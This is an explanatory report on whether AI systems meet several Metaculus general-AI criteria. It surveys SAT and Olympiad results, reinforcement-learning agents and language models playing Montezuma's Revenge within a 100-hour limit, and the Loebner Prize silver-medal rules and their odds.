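SAT scores are a poor measure of the limits of current models. GPT-4 was much weaker outside the SAT than its score of 700 might suggest. On the AMC 10, a mathematics competition for students in tenth grade and below, it answered 5 of 25 questions correctly, the average result of guessing randomly among the five options.

Two years later, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that this was just enough for a gold medal. In July 2026 several AI systems got full marks. An Olympiad problem can take a gifted student more than an hour, whereas SAT questions take a minute or two each and use standard school methods.

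Olympiad problems usually have no diagrams, so these results are not direct evidence that a model can read an exam page. Figures also did not raise GPT-4's score on the AMC 10. It got one more question right without them than with them, though that difference could easily be chance.

This gap in the evidence is less serious because the pass mark is low. A system can miss about a third of the questions and still score 600, and GPT-4 scored 690 without seeing any of the figures. A current model that solves nearly every SAT problem it reads correctly would fail only if it misread roughly a third of the exam. Today's leading models therefore very likely meet this criterion as it now stands, including the requirement to work from images.

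## Montezuma's Revenge and reinforcement-learning systems

Before the Metaculus question opened in January 2020, an AI system had finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone. It needed about two billion frames, which is more than a year of continuous play. The question allows 100 hours of play, and that limit has proved much harder to meet than the requirement to get through the rooms.

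Nearly all the systems built to play Montezuma's Revenge use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a reward. In Atari games the reward is normally the score. Researchers call the learning system an "agent" and run the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console.

### Four keys and six doors

Robert Jaeger was 16 when he developed the game, which Parker Brothers published in 1984, according to the encyclopedia article *Montezuma's Revenge (video game)*. The full version's temple has 99 rooms, but the Atari 2600 cartridge had less space. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) describes the Atari 2600 game as having three levels of 24 rooms each, arranged in a pyramid. The Metaculus author almost certainly meant the 24 rooms of the first level.

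The player has to get past skulls, snakes, spiders, laser gates and disappearing floors, and a long fall is fatal. The player also has to ration keys. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), a paper from OpenAI, explains that the level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player must leave two of the easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. An agent that takes every reward as soon as it can will run out of keys before it reaches the last room.

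An agent finishes the level by reaching that last room. This is good evidence of skill, but it does not by itself show that the agent has explored all the other rooms, as Metaculus requires.

### Why random play fails

An untrained agent starts by pressing buttons more or less at random, and it cannot learn from the score until it earns points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come from a key in the first room. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps needed to get it: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole, jump to a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left while jumping over an enemy, and climb a third ladder.

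Suppose, for illustration, that random button-pressing gets the explorer through each of those six movements one time in ten, and that every failure means starting again. The chance of completing all six is then one in a million. If an attempt lasts ten seconds, a random player would need about 10 million seconds, or 2,800 hours, on average to reach the key, which is only the start of the level. If the chance for each movement is one in 20, it would take 64 times as long, because all six movements have to succeed.

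The deep Q-network, or DQN, which DeepMind presented in 2015, had this problem. It uses a neural network to estimate, from the screen, how many points each move will eventually bring. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate and occasionally makes a random one. This worked on many other Atari games, where random moves soon score points. On Montezuma's Revenge, DQN still scored 0 after 200 million frames, or 926 hours of play. Without any points to learn from, it could not learn which moves led towards the key.

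### Rewards for novelty

One solution is to give the agent a second reward for reaching places it has rarely seen. The agent then has something to learn from before it scores any points.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration* estimated how often the agent had met similar screens and gave it a bonus roughly proportional to one over the square root of that count. A screen seen 100 times therefore earned about a tenth as much as one seen once. After 50 million frames (231 hours), an agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, while the same agent without it had visited two. The researchers read the explorer's location from the console's memory only to record its progress. The agent played from the screen, and the researchers did not reload saved positions to help it.

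Random network distillation (RND), a method OpenAI published in 2018, gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. A neural network with fixed, random settings converts each screen into a list of numbers. The numbers have no meaning, but the same screen always produces the same ones. A second network learns to predict them, training only on screens the agent has visited. Its predictions become accurate for familiar screens and stay poor for unfamiliar ones, so RND uses the size of the error as the bonus. The agent learns to collect this bonus along with the game's points.

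RND averaged 8,152 points and typically found 22 of the 24 rooms. OpenAI announced that RND occasionally found all 24. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) gives somewhat higher figures for the best algorithm of the time, almost certainly RND: an average of 11,347, a maximum of 17,500, and one attempt in ten that finished the first level. RND had no built-in knowledge of the game, no human examples and no saved positions to return to.

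RND is still one of the cleanest results on the game in all of those respects. It failed the Metaculus criterion because it used two billion frames of play, which is about 9,260 hours, or 93 times the limit.

The OpenAI paper also reports that RND was good at local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch or avoid an object, but could not plan over long periods. The doors require such planning because an agent that saves a key for a room it has not yet found gives up a reward now for one that may be minutes away.

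Later novelty bonuses have needed less play before the agent starts scoring. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a method that rewards an agent for how much its predictions are improving, rather than how wrong they are. This avoids a known weakness of curiosity-based methods, in which the agent fixates on something it can never predict, such as television static. The method began to score on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND. If each step lasts the usual four frames, 20 million steps is about 370 hours of play, and scoring some points is still far from exploring the whole level.

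### Remembering places and going back

A novelty bonus disappears as the agent collects it. As *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) describes, an agent may collect part of the bonus around a promising doorway and then wander off. The doorway now offers less reward than before, although the agent has never seen what lies behind it, and the agent may never find its way back.

Adrien Ecoffet and four colleagues, most of them at Uber, addressed this with a method they called Go-Explore. In the version without built-in knowledge of the game, the search works as follows:

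1. The program shrinks each screen to a tiny image. Screens that look the same at that size count as one place, called a cell.
2. For every cell it has reached, it keeps the best route there and a saved copy of the game at that point.
3. It picks a cell, favouring those it has rarely visited, and loads the saved copy.
4. It makes random moves from there, adds any new cells to its collection, and returns to step 3.

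Random play is much more effective here than it was for DQN. In the invented example above, a program that has completed three of the six movements can start its next attempt from that point, so it needs only three more successes, each with a one-in-ten chance.

*Go-Explore* (2019) reports that the search finished the first level in 57% of runs within 1.2 billion frames, or 5,556 hours. Successful runs took an average of 640 million frames, or 2,963 hours. The search visited an average of 35 rooms, more than the 24 in the first level because some runs continued into the second.

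The search produces a list of moves rather than an agent that can play. The game also behaved identically every time in this version, so a fixed list always had the same result. The researchers therefore added a second phase, in which a neural network learned to follow the discovered routes in a less predictable version of the game. The trained networks finished the first level in nearly all attempts. In the 2021 version of the work, the average score without built-in game knowledge was 43,791, about five times RND's.

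Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, raised this to 196,312, with a best result of 263,111. Their search, developed at Google, runs 128 copies of the game in four groups. In each copy, the explorer mostly repeats one randomly chosen action for a short burst. When an explorer dies, the program replaces that copy with a duplicate of the most successful one in its group. It ranks copies by score and breaks ties using RND's measure of novelty. Most copies have the same score, so novelty often decides the ranking, and exploration failed when the researchers removed it.

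This method works even when the game is not perfectly predictable. A quarter of the time, the emulator repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, a standard way to prevent agents from memorising a sequence of moves. The researchers gave the search a signal when the explorer lost a life, and they blocked a bug that it could have exploited for points. They did not give it a map or the locations of the keys.

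The search alone took 400 million frames per run, or 1,852 hours. Training a network to play from the results took far more. The scores are the highest of any system discussed here, but the method far exceeds the 100-hour limit.

### Learning from people

An agent can avoid most of the exploration if it learns from a human demonstration. In OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), an agent reached 74,500 points after learning from one recorded game by a human player. It started near the end of the recording, only a few correct moves from the next reward. Once it could collect that reward, training moved the starting point slightly earlier, and repeated this until the agent was starting from the beginning. At each stage the agent had to learn only a short new stretch before reaching a part of the game it already knew. The second phases of Go-Explore and of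 Mhammedi and Cohan's method work in much the same way, but use routes the program found itself.

DeepMind also trained agents in 2018 using YouTube videos of the game, GamesBeat reported. These videos are harder to learn from than OpenAI's recording, because they show the screen but not which buttons the player pressed, and the colours and picture size can vary between videos. DeepMind therefore rewarded the agent for reaching a series of moments from a video in order.

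The Metaculus wording does not clearly exclude either approach. A demonstration is visual, and the question's author did not require the system to discover the route alone. But he did ask for a system that can "learn" the game and "explore" its rooms, and an agent following a recorded route does little exploring. OpenAI's agent also depended on loading positions from the middle of a game, which a player with a joystick cannot do.

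### Agent57

In March 2020, two months after the question opened, DeepMind announced Agent57, the first agent to beat a human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It combines RND's bonus, which fades over training, with a second bonus for places that are new within the current game. The second bonus resets when a new game starts, so the agent still has a reason to cross familiar rooms to reach unexplored ones. Agent57 also learns a range of strategies, some more exploratory than others, and learns which to use as training proceeds.

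The human baseline is a poor measure of exploration. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) explains that for most of the games it came from a professional games tester who had about two hours of practice. The tester's score was an average over about 20 plays of at most five minutes each, and Grace quickly found higher scores online for some of the games. Five minutes is little time to visit 24 rooms, so an agent could beat the baseline on Montezuma's Revenge and still leave much of the level unseen.

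Agent57 is also the least data-efficient of these systems. Carlson puts the training of Agent57 and its immediate predecessor at tens of billions of frames. Even 20 billion frames would be about 92,600 hours, or more than ten years, of play. MEME, a later DeepMind agent based on Agent57, scored 9,429 on Montezuma's Revenge in Mhammedi and Cohan's comparison, only slightly more than RND.

### How much play 100 hours allows

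The 100-hour limit equals 21.6 million frames. Most agents choose an action once every four frames and hold it in between, so they can make 5.4 million decisions within the limit. This is generous by human standards, since the professional tester had about two hours to practise.

The table shows the published amounts of play converted to hours. "Saved states" means the program could load earlier positions instead of playing its way back to them.

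| System | Frames | Hours | Result | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 926 | No points | None |
| Count-based bonus (2016) | 50 million | 231 | 15 rooms | None |
| RND (2018) | About 2 billion | About 9,260 | Usually 22 rooms, occasionally 24 | None |
| Go-Explore (2019), search only | 640 million | 2,963 | Level finished, average of successful runs | Saved states |
| Agent57 (2020) | Tens of billions | Over 90,000 | Beat the human baseline | None |
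| Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), search only | 400 million | 1,852 | Average of 98,249 points | Saved states |
| Go-Explore as rerun by Carlson (2026), search only | 42 million | 194 | All 24 rooms, median of successful runs | Saved states and game knowledge |

Carlson's experiment comes closest to the Metaculus criterion because it measured how long a program took to reach every room. He ran Go-Explore 50 times, for up to 60 million frames each. It reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of the runs, and the median successful run took 42 million frames, or 194 hours, which is about twice the limit.

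He had designed TopoExplore to do better by adding a bonus for exploring from the edges of an area that the program has surrounded but not entered. It was faster at first, finding its fifth room after a median of 690,000 frames, or about three hours, compared with 990,000 for ordinary Go-Explore. But the advantage soon faded because the temple's layout rarely lets the program surround a room without entering it. TopoExplore reached the last room in 60% of runs, after a median of 43 million frames.

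Go-Explore's 31 successful runs took a median of 194 hours, though some may have taken less than 100. Even those would be doubtful passes, because the Metaculus question allows only visual inputs and this version used built-in knowledge of the game, such as the explorer's position and how many keys it held. That knowledge makes the search much easier, because the program can distinguish being in a room with a key from being in the same room without one. On a shrunken image of the screen, the difference may be only a few pixels or disappear entirely.

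The 194 hours also understates how much play would be needed without saved states. Suppose a program has to explore a room for 20 seconds, and the room is two minutes from the start. With a saved position it uses only 20 seconds of play, but walking there first raises the total to 140 seconds, assuming it survives the journey. Over thousands of attempts, a program that had to play its way back to each room would use several times as much of its allowed play time. The tester who set the human baseline was not allowed to save or reload games, and "standard controls" in the Metaculus wording suggests the same rule.

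Carlson's figures are for the search, in which the program makes random moves from saved positions and the game behaves identically every time. The search finds routes to all 24 rooms, but the program could not cope if a skull were in a different place. A lenient judge might accept that as exploring the rooms, but it would be hard to say the program had learned the game. Training a network to follow the routes reliably would take more play.

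Mhammedi and Cohan's search avoids two of these objections because it uses no built-in map and works despite some unpredictability. After 100 million frames, or 463 hours, the routes it had found scored 48,444 points on average. That is almost three times the best score reported for RND, so many runs had probably finished the first level well before then. But the score does not measure how many rooms a program has visited, and the search relies on saved states throughout.

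*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents an agent called Wayfarer, which fits the wording of the criterion better. It learns from a single continuous stream of play, as a person would, and does not load saved positions. It also learns skills that last for many moves, such as crossing a room or going down a ladder, and can choose a whole skill as one decision. Reaching the first key takes dozens of button presses but only about six such skills, so an agent choosing among skills should be much more likely to find the right sequence than one pressing buttons at random.

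Wayfarer learns these skills as it plays. It learns which parts of the game change slowly, such as the room the explorer is in, and practises moving from one such region to another. Those skills take it to new places, and what it sees there improves the next set of skills. Lintunen and Machado report the best results so far among agents trained on a single stream of play across ten difficult Atari games, with some of the largest gains on Montezuma's Revenge. The record is for score, so it does not establish that Wayfarer explored all 24 rooms within 100 hours.

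No specialised agent has clearly met the criterion. RND met every part except the limit on play, using about 93 times the allowed amount. Go-Explore has come within a factor of two of the limit, but only with help that the criterion's wording seems to exclude.

### Forecasts about the game

Metaculus users overestimated progress on Montezuma's Revenge in a separate question, *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021). Forty-two forecasters predicted the best score by January 2022 for a system without built-in knowledge of the game. Their median was 80,950, but the question resolved at 43,791, Go-Explore's score.

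A nearly identical question, Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), had a deadline of February 2023. Its median forecast was 1.08 million, more than 13 times the other question's median, although its deadline was only 13 months later. Both questions resolved at 43,791. Mhammedi and Cohan's 2026 result is well above the lower forecast but less than a fifth of the higher one.

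A third question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), has a much stricter limit on play. The system must learn the game in under 30 minutes, which is 108,000 frames or 27,000 decisions. The question was still open in November 2025, when the forecast date was 29 April 2026. TopoExplore typically needed more than six times the 30-minute limit to find its fifth room, even with saved states and built-in knowledge.

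The weakly general AI criteria also link to a Metaculus question about "competency" at Montezuma's Revenge. An answer to that question would settle this criterion only if the question set the same conditions on rooms, inputs and hours.

An agent that explored all 24 rooms in an afternoon would still pass only one of the question's four tests. The agents described here turn screen images into joystick moves, and none can read an exam paper or hold a conversation. Connecting one to a chatbot would not help, because the question excludes systems assembled from specialised parts.

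## Montezuma's Revenge and general-purpose models

In September 2026 OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra reached the third level of Montezuma's Revenge. No other model that can also hold a conversation and sit an exam seems to have got that far. The run may well have met the Atari criterion, but that depends on which rooms Astra entered and what information it had besides the screen. Nobody seems to have published either detail.

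### How a language model plays a video game

The agents in the previous section turn each screen directly into a joystick move. A large language model that can read images plays more slowly, using software called a harness that connects it to the game. The harness sends the model a screenshot, instructions and any notes the model has kept. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with a command such as "hold right for half a second, then jump". The harness carries out the command as key presses, then sends the model a new screenshot.

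In an ordinary run of this kind, playing the game does not change the model itself. Its only record of earlier play is its notes and the recent screenshots and messages that the harness resends. If its notes omit that a door is locked, the model may later cross several rooms to try it again.

The model is also slow. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the explorer has to jump over a skull that rolls back and forth. A single screenshot does not show which way the skull is rolling. If the model takes ten seconds to answer, the skull will have moved by the time the explorer jumps, unless the harness pauses the game.

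### Early attempts

*Atari-GPT* (Waytowich, White and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on Atari games and concluded that the models could not yet control the games directly without special training.

A year later, *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on Montezuma's Revenge itself. The prompt contained four recent frames, spaced out to show what was moving, along with a list of the available moves and one sentence asking what the model would do next to beat the game. GPT-4o scored 0, compared with 4,753 for a human. It worked out that it had to fetch the key, but it kept mistiming the movements needed to reach it.

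GPT-4o did much better on Freeway, where the player mostly has to keep moving up across a busy road. It scored 21 points, against 29.6 for a human. The model could often name the right goal in games where it could not carry out the moves, which Sasso and colleagues call a "knowing-doing gap".

### The Operator trial

In January 2025 a GitHub user called koratkar (2025) tested the first version of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen, on a simplified version of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. People sometimes cite the resulting essay, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, as evidence about the Metaculus question, but Operator never played the Atari game.

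Koratkar had made a new game with another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and adjusted it so that Operator could make out the objects on the screen. The player had to move a black square past hazards and up a ladder to a green circle. Operator recognised the hazards and worked out how to use a poorly explained grappling tool, but it got stuck on the ladder. It kept drifting left, and the square climbed so slowly that Operator could not detect any progress. After about ten minutes and several hints, koratkar told it to keep pressing "up" and trust that the square was moving. Operator finished the game about half a minute later.

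Koratkar argued that Operator had satisfied the Atari criterion as originally intended, because it could correct its mistakes, try new strategies and act on advice. Koratkar also conceded that the real game's graphics and timing seemed far beyond Operator. The criterion names the real game, so Operator does not meet it. The trial is weak evidence even of Operator's ability to explore, because the instructions explained the ladder and a person was on hand who could see the problem and help.

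By the middle of 2026, general models could finish much longer games, at least when they could think for as long as they liked before each move. Pokémon allows this, but Montezuma's Revenge requires players to time their jumps over skulls. Claude Opus 4.7 completed Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). In June another Anthropic model, Fable, completed Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours.

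### Krug's run with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Joey Krug, probably the investor who co-founded the prediction market Augur, had Astra play Montezuma's Revenge. The only available written account seems to be a machine-written summary, so the details are uncertain. According to that summary, the game was often paused while Astra reasoned, and Krug ended the run at level 3 to save money. Krug also doubted that the run met the detailed requirements of the Metaculus question.

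Even with those doubts, Astra's result is a large improvement on GPT-4o's score of zero. Astra reached level 3, so it must have finished the first two levels, but it is unclear whether it finished the third. Even the first level requires saving keys, the kind of long-term planning that OpenAI's RND agent lacked. The run ended because of its cost, not because Astra had reached an obvious limit.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is mostly about programming, science, office work and using a computer. OpenAI did not present Astra as a game-playing system. Nobody seems to have published a more complete run of Montezuma's Revenge by any general-purpose model between September and early December 2026.

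### Did Astra visit all 24 rooms?

As with the earlier agents, finishing a level does not prove that Astra explored all of it. TASVideos' *Montezuma's Revenge* explains that in the Commodore 64 version, the player only has to reach a treasure room at the bottom of the pyramid. The player needs only enough keys for the doors on the way, so a direct route very probably skips some side rooms.

In an extreme example on TASVideos, a site that collects game runs made with software tools, the player completes every level of one version of the game while skipping almost every room. The player does this by pressing up and down together on a ladder, which a normal joystick does not allow, so Astra is unlikely to have used the trick. But a record of levels completed would be the same for that run as for one in which the player explored everything.

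Any walkthroughs of the game that Astra had read may have made it less likely to visit every room. Walkthroughs usually explain how to reach the treasure, whereas the novelty bonuses described in the previous section reward an agent for going anywhere new. Unless Krug told Astra to enter every room, it had little reason to make detours.

The author almost certainly meant the 24 rooms of the first level. A lenient reader might count rooms across levels, which is a strained reading, and Astra may well have entered 24 of the 48 rooms in the first two levels.

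A more reasonable argument is that a model able to finish two levels could have visited the remaining rooms if asked. This could be enough to show that Astra qualifies, because the criterion concerns what a system is "able to" do. But it is still an inference, and some side rooms may be dangerous or need a key that the direct route uses elsewhere. A direct demonstration would have to include those rooms.

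### Does paused time count towards the 100 hours?

The criterion sets the limit at the "equivalent" of less than 100 hours of real-time play, so the limit applies to the amount of play, and researchers may run the game faster than normal. The same method of counting should work for a game that runs slowly or stops, so time spent paused would not count toward the limit.

So Krug's run was very probably within the limit. Neither its length nor its cost seems to be public, but a similar experiment gives an idea of both. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that in early September an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra play through Portal, a 3D puzzle game. The run took about 24 hours, but only about two of those were play, because the game stayed paused while Astra thought. Astra made 3,336 tool calls, which would have cost $571 at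 OpenAI's usual prices, though CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered the run.

At that rate, 100 hours of play would take 50 days and cost about $28,600. Someone who stopped at level 3 to save money probably used a small fraction of that. The total should include any earlier attempts whose notes Astra kept, because it would have learned from those too.

If the 100 hours meant time on the clock, pauses would use up most of the allowance. In Portal, Astra made about one tool call for every two seconds of play, and each call took 26 seconds on average. At that pace, it would get about eight hours of play. It would get less in a game that needs closer control. If Montezuma's Revenge required a call every half-second of play, Astra would get slightly less than two hours. Krug's run could have met even this limit, but confirming that would require a log of its times.

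On the strictest reading, "real-time play" rules out any pausing. Astra would then almost certainly fail, because the explorer would die long before Astra decided what to do.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) measured how much pausing helped earlier models. It tested seven models on ten games, mostly well-known 1990s titles such as Doom II and Kirby's Dream Land. The models received the screen and a basic description of the aims and controls. The games ran in real time in the main test, and three also had a version that paused while the model was thinking.

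The best models completed an average of 0.48% of the games in real time and 1.6% with pauses. The averages differ only because the researchers divided by ten games in the real-time test and three in the test with pauses. In both tests, these models got 4.8% of the way through Kirby's Dream Land and failed to reach the first checkpoint in any other game. Pausing did help GPT-4o, which went from 0% to 4.8% on Kirby, and Zhang and colleagues also saw better play in general when they examined the runs in finer detail.

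Many of the failures were unrelated to speed. In a Zelda game, the models saw that the exit was at the bottom of the room and kept pressing "down" wherever the character was standing. In Doom II, GPT-4o deleted its notes on where it had been and went back and forth between the same areas. A player with that habit would struggle to explore 24 rooms. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to Astra's ability. But their failures suggest that pausing alone cannot explain how Astra got to level 3.

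Pausing also has a precedent. In most reinforcement-learning research on Atari games, the emulator waits for the agent to choose a move before it shows the next frame, and the Metaculus author must have expected systems of that kind. But a small game-playing network chooses so quickly that it could usually keep up with a real console, while Astra could not. The Atari 2600 also had no pause button, so a human player never gets half a minute to plan a jump. Still, the word "equivalent" supports counting only the time spent playing, and a judge who followed the wording would probably accept the pauses.

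### What did Astra receive besides the screen?

The criterion allows "just visual inputs and standard controls". CozyBlaze's Portal harness would have broken that rule because it gave Astra the player's position as well as screenshots. If Krug's harness supplied the explorer's coordinates in the same way, the run does not meet the criterion. Exact coordinates would help a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, because starting a jump slightly too late can be fatal.

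A harness can completely change a result. Under the VideoGameBench rules, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the first checkpoint in Pokémon Crystal, but it finished the very similar Pokémon Blue in a public run with a different harness. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to special tools for finding routes and managing memory, and to a developer who changed the harness during the run and sometimes gave the model direct instructions.

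Help with memory is easier to defend than help with seeing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unfamiliar turn-based games under two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting with a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% with one that also preserved its earlier reasoning. A harness like the second should be acceptable to Metaculus, because it improved Astra's memory without showing it anything more of the games, and human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

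Tools that the model makes for itself are harder to classify. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a maze solver and a program to track moving guards. Astra would still be working from visual inputs if it wrote a program to find the skull in a screenshot of Montezuma's Revenge, but not if the program read the skull's position from the emulator's memory. Reloading saved games would be as doubtful for Astra as it was for Go-Explore.

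*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness with separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning, which researchers can switch on and off. Running Astra with and without each kind of help would show how much of its progress in Montezuma's Revenge came from the model itself.

### Did Astra learn the game?

Astra had almost certainly been trained on some information about Montezuma's Revenge before it played. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guides and video walkthroughs for virtually every game exist online and may end up in training data. A sceptic could therefore say that Astra did not "learn" the game, because the locations of the keys were already in its training data.

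The question's wording gives that objection little support. Its author originally limited the number of SAT exams in the training data, so he had clearly thought about prior exposure, but he set no such limit for the game. A person who reads a guide before playing still has to learn how to play. GPT-4o's result also shows that knowing the goal helps little, since the model identified that it had to fetch the key but scored zero.

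Actual practice before the run would be a more serious problem. If OpenAI had used Montezuma's Revenge for reinforcement learning while training Astra, that play should count towards the 100 hours, and it could easily exceed the limit. It is less clear whether recordings of other people playing should count, because watching a game is not the same as playing it. Without OpenAI's help, outsiders can't check whether Astra's training included either.

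A stricter reader could take "learn" to mean that the system must get better as it plays. For the blog Planned Obsolescence, the most interesting thing about games is how far an agent can improve over several hours without a harness designed for the game. One of its forecasts for 2026 used Slay the Spire 2 because models had probably had less chance to memorise information about it than about the first game.

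Some models released earlier in 2026 did badly on this kind of test. Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play part of a card game, Earthborne Rangers, up to 30 times. Epoch gave the models the rulebook and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes, but their scores did not improve and stayed far below an expert's.

Astra seems to be much better at learning from play. It needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. This is evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar rules, but not that it can time a jump, because those games wait for each move. Krug would have to compare Astra's early attempts at Montezuma's Revenge with its later ones to show that it also improved at that game.

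### A run that would settle the criterion

Krug, or anyone else with access to Astra, could remove most of these doubts by repeating the run on the Atari 2600 version, sending Astra only screenshots, blocking saved games and telling it to enter every room before the treasure room. They would then publish the harness and a complete list of the key presses.

Anyone could use that list to replay the game in an emulator set to behave identically each time. They could read each room's number from the console's memory, which Astra itself would never have seen, and count the frames to get the exact amount of play.

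A second run could test how much Astra depends on guides. The harness would mirror every screenshot horizontally and swap the left and right controls. The game would be no harder for a newcomer, but following a memorised walkthrough would take the explorer the wrong way.

This would not be very expensive. If Astra needed an hour of game time and made a decision every half-second, it would make 7,200 decisions. At the rates of the Portal run, those would take about 52 hours and cost about $1,200. By comparison, each result with the better harness in ARC Prize's test of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than $17,000.

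## The Loebner silver medal and the end of the contest

No program ever won the Loebner silver medal. The last contest that could have awarded it took place in September 2018, 16 months before the Metaculus question opened. A system can still meet the criterion because it requires a test of the same type, not the medal itself. The question's author relied on the Loebner prize for the details, so the contest's rules and transcripts are the best guide to how hard the test should be.

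### How the contest began

Hugh Loebner trained as a sociologist, worked in university computing and made a fortune from brass fittings. He thought of the contest in the early 1980s, while planning an AI program of his own. He recalled in *Why a Loebner Prize* that even if his program could pass Turing's test, he realised he would have nowhere to prove it. He never wrote the program. In 1990 he agreed to pay for a contest organised by the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, a research centre in Massachusetts. According to the Loebner Prize website, he pledged $100,000 and a gold medal for the first computer whose responses were indistinguishable from a human's.

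The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organisers thought no program had any chance in an open conversation, so they limited each program and each human confederate to a single topic and told the judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". They found the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and picked people with no special knowledge of computing. Equipment failures reduced the number of confederates to two and each conversation to about seven minutes.

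Five of the ten judges mistook the winning program for a human. Its author, Joseph Weintraub, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so its nonsense looked deliberate. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, one of the human confederates, for a computer. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

Fooling half the judges would later be enough for the silver medal. The comparison is rough, because the 1991 judges sorted eight terminals into humans and machines instead of choosing between one of each. Still, a very simple program fooled half of the judges when they were untrained and not allowed to ask trick questions, so the result of such a test depends heavily on who the judges are and what they may ask.

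The organisers had dropped the limit on topics by 1995. In a letter to the online magazine Salon, Loebner (2003) called the limit a "horrible rule" and asked how the contest without it differed from the test Turing had described.

### Bronze, silver and gold

The bronze medal and a few thousand dollars went each year to the best program entered, however poorly it performed. The bronze was the only medal anyone ever won.

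The silver medal and $25,000 were for a program that could pass for human in a text conversation. To win gold and the $100,000, a program also had to handle sound and images. Loebner (2001) told the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad by email that he believed Turing had meant the test to be broader than people recognised. He had wanted to include robotics too, but the prize committee would not agree. He added the audio-visual requirement after the whole committee had resigned, and it caused uproar in online AI forums.

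Loebner set out the rule for silver in October 2005, when he posted the next year's rules online as *Loebner Prize 2006 $2000 and a Bronze Medal*. Four judges would each question four programs, and each program would be paired with a different human confederate for each judge. Judges had to divide 100 points between the program and the human according to how human they seemed, and ties were not allowed, so one of them had to get at least 51. A program would win silver if two or more judges gave it the higher score. Loebner reasoned that two judges would then have independently found the program more human than two different people.

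The International Herald Tribune (2001) and the BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* (2019) also reported that a program had to fool half the judges. However, one of the 2014 judges wrote in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who’s there?* that silver required fooling three judges out of four. The rule may have been different that year, or the judge may have misremembered it. Half is probably the right figure for 2018, since it appears in reports from both before and after 2014 and in the only account from Loebner himself.

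### The 2018 final

The last traditional final took place on 8 September 2018 at Bletchley Park, the English country house where Turing worked as a codebreaker during the Second World War. It involved four judges, four programs and four human confederates. In each of four rounds, a judge spent 25 minutes exchanging messages with one program and one human, without knowing which was which. Each judge questioned all four programs, so each program was tested for 100 minutes in total.

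The silver medal test was much more demanding than the one in Turing's 1950 prediction. He expected that by 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, which people often turn into a pass mark of 30%. The silver medal required a program to fool half the judges after 25 minutes.

Steve Worswick, a designer from Leeds, won the bronze medal in 2018 with his chatbot Mitsuku. It was the fourth of Mitsuku's five wins. Worswick told the BBC that judges could usually identify the program within the first few questions.

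### The odds of winning silver

Even a perfect imitation of a human would fail to win silver almost a third of the time. Suppose a program is so convincing that all four judges have to guess. Each judge is then equally likely to choose the program or the human, which gives 16 equally likely combinations of verdicts. The program fools nobody in one combination and only one judge in four. In the other 11 it fools at least two judges and wins silver, so its chance of winning is 11/16, or about 69%.

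The table shows how the chance of winning silver depends on how often a program fools a single judge, assuming the judges decide independently.

| Chance of fooling each judge | Silver if two of four judges are enough | Silver if three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 30% | 35% | 8% |
| 50% (perfect imitation) | 69% | 31% |
| 75% | 95% | 74% |

The Metaculus question requires a system to "reliably pass" a test of this type. If that means winning silver nearly every time, even a perfect imitation of a human is not good enough, because it would win two contests in a row only 47% of the time. Judges would have to find the program more human than the actual humans, as in the last row of the table.

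A larger panel would make this problem worse. With 100 judges, a perfect imitation would pass only 54% of the time, because it would have to fool at least half of them and would fool half on average. If it had to fool only 40, it would pass 98% of the time.

But "reliably" is still useful, because a single silver medal would prove little. A program that fooled each judge only 30% of the time would have about a one-in-three chance of winning one. "Reliably" is probably best read as requiring that informed judges do little or no better than chance over many conversations. A hundred conversations, unlike four, would usually be enough to distinguish the 30% program from a perfect imitation.

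### What the programs were like

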